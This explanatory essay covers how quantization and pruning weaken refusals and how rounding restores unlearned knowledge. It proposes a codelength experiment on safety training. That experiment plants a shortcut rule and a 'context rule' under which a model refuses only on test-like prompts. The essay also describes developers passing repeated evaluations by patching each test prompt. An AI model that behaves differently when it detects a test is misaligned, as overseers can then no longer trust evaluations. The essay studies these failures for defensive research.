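Developers often prune or quantize a model to run it on cheaper hardware, but this can weaken refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six models, with up to about 7 billion weights, in several number formats. In nine of the 51 combinations, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while a standard measure of text quality fell by less than two points or improved.

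The largest change in refusals varied greatly between formats:

| Format | Nominal bits per weight | Largest change in refusal rate, points |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 2.7 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 16.4 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 51.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 56.8 |

(These figures rely on a language model's judgement of each reply. The 68-point drop comes from a different way of detecting refusals.)

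Three of these formats use about four bits per weight, yet one hardly changed refusals and the other two removed most of them in some models. The number of bits that refusals need can't explain this difference, so it must come from how each format rounds the weights. Kadadekar also measured how much quantization changed the direction associated with refusal in the models' internal representations. The cosine similarity between the original and quantized directions stayed above 0.97 in every model tested, where 1 would mean no change. The models therefore kept an internal signal for refusal even where most refusals had disappeared.

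Other studies also disagree about which kind of compression damages safety training. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that refusals broke down sharply when pruning removed 30% to 50% of the weights, while a four-bit format called NF4 preserved them better. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports problems after pruning only 10% to 20%, and gives an example where NF4 made a small Qwen model comply with a request it had refused.

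Pruning can even make a model refuse more. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes pruning aimed at the weights that produce harmful responses. This reduced harmful output and increased refusals in models with safety training, but refusals fell in models without it.

Research on unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, helps explain the effect of rounding. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) showed that quantization, which rounds a model's weights, can bring back knowledge the model had supposedly lost. According to *QUAIL* (2026), this happens because unlearning changes most weights by less than one rounding step.

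Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1. A four-bit format divides this range into 16 steps of 0.125. If unlearning moves a weight by 0.01, the weight has an 8% chance (0.01/0.125) of crossing into another step, so rounding undoes 92% of the changes. With eight bits, each step is about 0.008 wide, so every change of 0.01 crosses at least one boundary.

Newer methods avoid the problem. *KUDA* (2026) reports that the unlearned knowledge did not consistently return at eight or four bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports robust unlearning at four bits. Its method perturbs only about 0.1% of the weights during training, so that small changes to the final weights have little effect on the unlearning.

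Rounding a model's weights erases small changes, whether they encode a rule or memorized examples. Morris and colleagues improved a model's mathematics with an update of 13 numbers, each of which moved many weights along a fixed direction. A similar update could encode a refusal rule in about 200 bits and still disappear in a coarse format, because it might move each weight only slightly. A lookup table that relied on large changes to a few weights could survive the same rounding. So if refusals disappear when a developer quantizes a model, the model had not necessarily memorized them.

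Compressing the weight update on its own is a better test of memorization than compressing the whole model, because the developer can fit the rounding steps to the update. A coarse format for the whole model uses steps that fit the pretrained weights, and those steps may be far too large for the update.

### An experiment with four known answers

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply online codelength or EDL directly to safety training. Donoway and colleagues developed EDL partly with safety in mind, but their experiments measure arithmetic and reasoning. The studies of refusals measure how often a model refuses, not how many bits its refusals take to encode. So nobody knows whether codelength would reveal anything about a safety-trained model that an ordinary test set would not.

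To find out, a researcher could train four groups of models in which the right diagnosis is known in advance. All of them would start from the same pretrained model and train on the same 4,000 prompts in the same order. Only the labels would differ. Each prompt either has or lacks a surface cue, such as a numbered list, and either looks like a test or like ordinary use. Three of the groups follow these rules:

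| Kind of prompt | Number | Intended rule | Shortcut | Context rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, cue, test | 1,800 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Harmless, no cue, test | 1,800 | Comply | Comply | Comply |
| Harmful, no cue, test | 100 | Refuse | Comply | Refuse |
| Harmless, cue, test | 100 | Comply | Refuse | Comply |
| Harmful, cue, ordinary use | 100 | Refuse | Refuse | Comply |
| Harmless, no cue, ordinary use | 100 | Comply | Comply | Comply |

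The fourth group gets a coin-flip label for every prompt, so its models can only memorize. The other three groups have the same labels on 3,700 of the 4,000 prompts. Their labels on the remaining 300 make each group's planted rule the best explanation of its labels. A network might still memorize those 300 as exceptions, so the researcher has to test each model on new prompts to confirm that it learned the rule planted in its data.

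The label can be a single word, "refuse" or "comply", which keeps harmful answers out of the training data and means the codelength measures only the decision. If a model writes full replies instead, the researcher has to estimate the probability of refusal from samples. If none of ten samples is a refusal, the estimate is zero and a "refuse" label has an infinite codelength. Adding 0.5 to both the number of refusals and the number of compliant replies keeps the codelength finite. The correct label then takes 4.46 bits if all ten samples are wrong and 0.07 bits if all ten are right.

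The researcher should also measure the original model's loss on all the prompts, because some models refuse before any safety training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* notes that pretrained Qwen models do this.

### Ordering the prompts by family

Suppose the 4,000 prompts belong to 50 families of 80, such as fraud, weapons and stalking, and each family contains both harmful and harmless requests. If the researcher shuffles the prompts, the model soon sees examples from every family, so a low loss on later prompts could mean that it learned a separate rule for each family.

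The alternative is to send one family at a time, split into a block of 20 labels and a block of 60. A network trained on all the earlier families encodes the first block. The researcher then retrains it with those 20 labels included and encodes the second. Once training is well under way, one might see these codelengths for each new family:

| What the network learns | First 20 labels, bits | Next 60 labels, bits |
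|---|---|---|
| A lookup | 20 | 60 |
| A separate rule for each family | 20 | 6 |
| One rule for all families | 2 | 6 |

The first block tests whether learning carries over to new families, and the second tests whether it carries over within a family. An ordinary test could also check whether learning carries over to a new family by leaving one out of training, but doing this for all 50 takes 50 training runs. The family order takes about as much computation as 49 of those runs, and it also shows how performance on new families improves as the number of trained families grows.

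The order of the families affects the result, so the researcher should repeat the procedure with several random orders. Each round of training should also include the earlier families, so that forgetting doesn't lengthen the code.

The planted shortcut would probably pass this test. A numbered list looks the same in a question about fraud as in one about weapons, so a network that relies on it should also need only about 2 bits for the first block. The context rule would probably pass for the same reason. Ordering by family can reveal a lookup or a set of local rules, but the researcher still needs prompts on which the remaining rules give different answers.

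### Comparing the measures with held-out loss

The researcher would calculate the final loss on several test sets that are progressively further from the training data: rewordings of trained prompts, new requests from the same families, requests from families left out of training, and requests in other languages or longer conversations. A separate set would contain only prompts for which the planted rules require different responses. These sets would show where each model stops refusing.

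Calculating EDL on the same sets adds only one piece of new information, the online codelength *C*. Both *C* and the number of training labels (4,000) are the same for every test set, so only the test loss changes. A graph of EDL against distance is therefore the graph of the loss, turned upside down and rescaled.

EDL values on distant sets are also easy to misread. Suppose *C* is 600 bits and the loss is 0.05 bits per label on new prompts from the training source, so EDL is 600 − 200 = 400 bits. If the loss on a distant set is 0.5 bits per label, EDL there is 600 − 2,000 = −1,400 bits. The original model may have done even worse on the distant prompts, so the negative value doesn't show that training made the model worse on them. Donoway and colleagues avoid this problem by defining EDL for a test set from the same source as the training data.

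The other two measures are the per-example gap, calculated using matched prompts and control models, and the size of the compressed weight update. Both should be by far the largest for the coin-flip models. It is harder to predict which models will have the smallest update, because pretraining may have made harm easier to recognize than a numbered list. In that case, the intended rule could have a smaller update than the shortcut.

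Codelength, gaps and update size are worth the extra work only if they identify the four groups better than held-out loss does. To check this, the researcher could train many models of each kind and use half of them to fit two simple classifiers, one using only held-out losses and the other also using the additional measures. Both would then classify the remaining models. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points with 20 test models and 5 points with 100, so it is more practical to start with small models and adapters that take little compute to train.

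The result will depend on which test prompts the classifiers may use. If they include prompts on which the rules disagree, held-out loss should identify all four groups, so the other measures could add little. If every test prompt is drawn from the same mixture as the training data and labeled by the same rule, held-out loss should identify only the coin-flip models. Codelength might then separate the other three, because some rules take more labels to learn than others.

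A classifier could succeed at that by learning how many bits one particular cue takes. The researcher should therefore plant several cues and test the classifier on models whose cues weren't used to fit it. If it fails on new cues, the measures can't help a developer who doesn't know which shortcut to look for.

### Obstacles in real safety training

Reinforcement learning supplies rewards instead of labels, but the online code still works in some cases. Suppose the reward is 1 when the model correctly decides whether to refuse and 0 otherwise. A receiver who has the right decision for each earlier prompt can then calculate every reward and reproduce the weights by repeating the training with the same random seed. The right decisions serve as the labels, and the sender encodes each new one using the model's current probability of refusing.

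Sending only the decisions is not enough if the reward also depends on tone, detail or a human's overall impression. The sender would then have to transmit the ratings too, which may take many more bits. A developer could still record the refusal loss on each batch before training on it. The losses would give a useful learning curve, but not a valid codelength for everything the model learned from.

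Near-duplicates are harder to remove from real safety data than from a planned experiment. Two prompts can ask about different topics but hide the request in the same template, almost word for word. If the developer groups prompts into families only by topic, the template will appear in many families, and a model that recognizes it will seem to generalize to new families. The developer should run the test twice, once with prompts grouped by topic and once with prompts grouped by template.

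Outside evaluators may not be able to run these tests. Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume an evaluator who can only send prompts to the model, while the developer sees every prompt and can train on it. Such an evaluator doesn't have the training prompts and so can't measure how far a test prompt is from them. The evaluator could ask the developer for first-pass losses by family, but would have to trust the figures or get permission to repeat part of the training.

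Each test may also become training data. Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study this with a simple game in which prompts are points on a circle. In each round, the evaluator tries the next of *p* equally spaced points. The developer adds that point to the training data, along with one copy of a known point shifted by a multiple of 1/*q* of the circle. Training on a point also protects every point within a distance ε of it.

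For five points and shifts of one third, the critical distance is 1/15 of the circle. Below it, the shifted copies never protect any of the evaluator's other points, so the developer has to patch all five one at a time. Just above it, a good choice of shifts protects all five after three rounds. Real prompts don't lie on a circle, but the example shows how a developer can pass a repeated test by patching each prompt individually. An evaluator should keep some families secret and use each only once.

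### Would training on reasons shorten the code?

Some developers now try to teach models the reasons for a rule as well as the rule. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic presents a training document that explains why its model Claude should behave in certain ways. The previous version listed separate principles. The new one still includes firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI says it is looking into ways to train models on why its principles matter.

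This suggests that after training on reasons, a model may need fewer bits to encode the right decisions for new kinds of request. Measuring codelength could test this hypothesis. The closest evidence comes from Wang, Qin and colleagues. They gave a language model written safety guidelines and asked it to reason through each harmful request before refusing. They kept the responses that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal, then fine-tuned a model on them without showing it the guidelines. They report that this model resisted disguised requests much better than one trained on short refusals.

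The model also trained on much more text per request and reasoned at length before answering each test prompt, so the improvement may not come from the reasons themselves. To separate these effects, a researcher could compare three versions of the training data: the decision alone, the decision followed by the reason for it, and the decision followed by a reason from a different prompt with the same decision. Because the reason comes after the decision, the model can't use it to work out the answer to a new prompt.

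A written reason may take hundreds of bits to encode, while the decision takes one. The researcher would therefore give the receiver the reasons for earlier prompts and count only the bits for the decisions. If the hypothesis is right, the first 20 labels in a new family should take fewer bits with the correct reasons than with the swapped ones. If both versions take the same number of bits, the benefit comes from the additional text.

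On the 3,800 prompts where harm and the numbered-list cue occur together, every decision fits both the intended rule and the shortcut, so no number of these labels will favour the intended rule. Written reasons could also help here, because they mention the harm but not the list. To test this, the researcher could train on these prompts alone, with and without reasons, and then encode the intended labels and the shortcut's labels for prompts where the two rules disagree. If the reasons work as intended, they should shorten the code for the intended labels and lengthen the code for the shortcut's. But a model could learn to write about harm while still deciding by the list, in which case neither code would change much.
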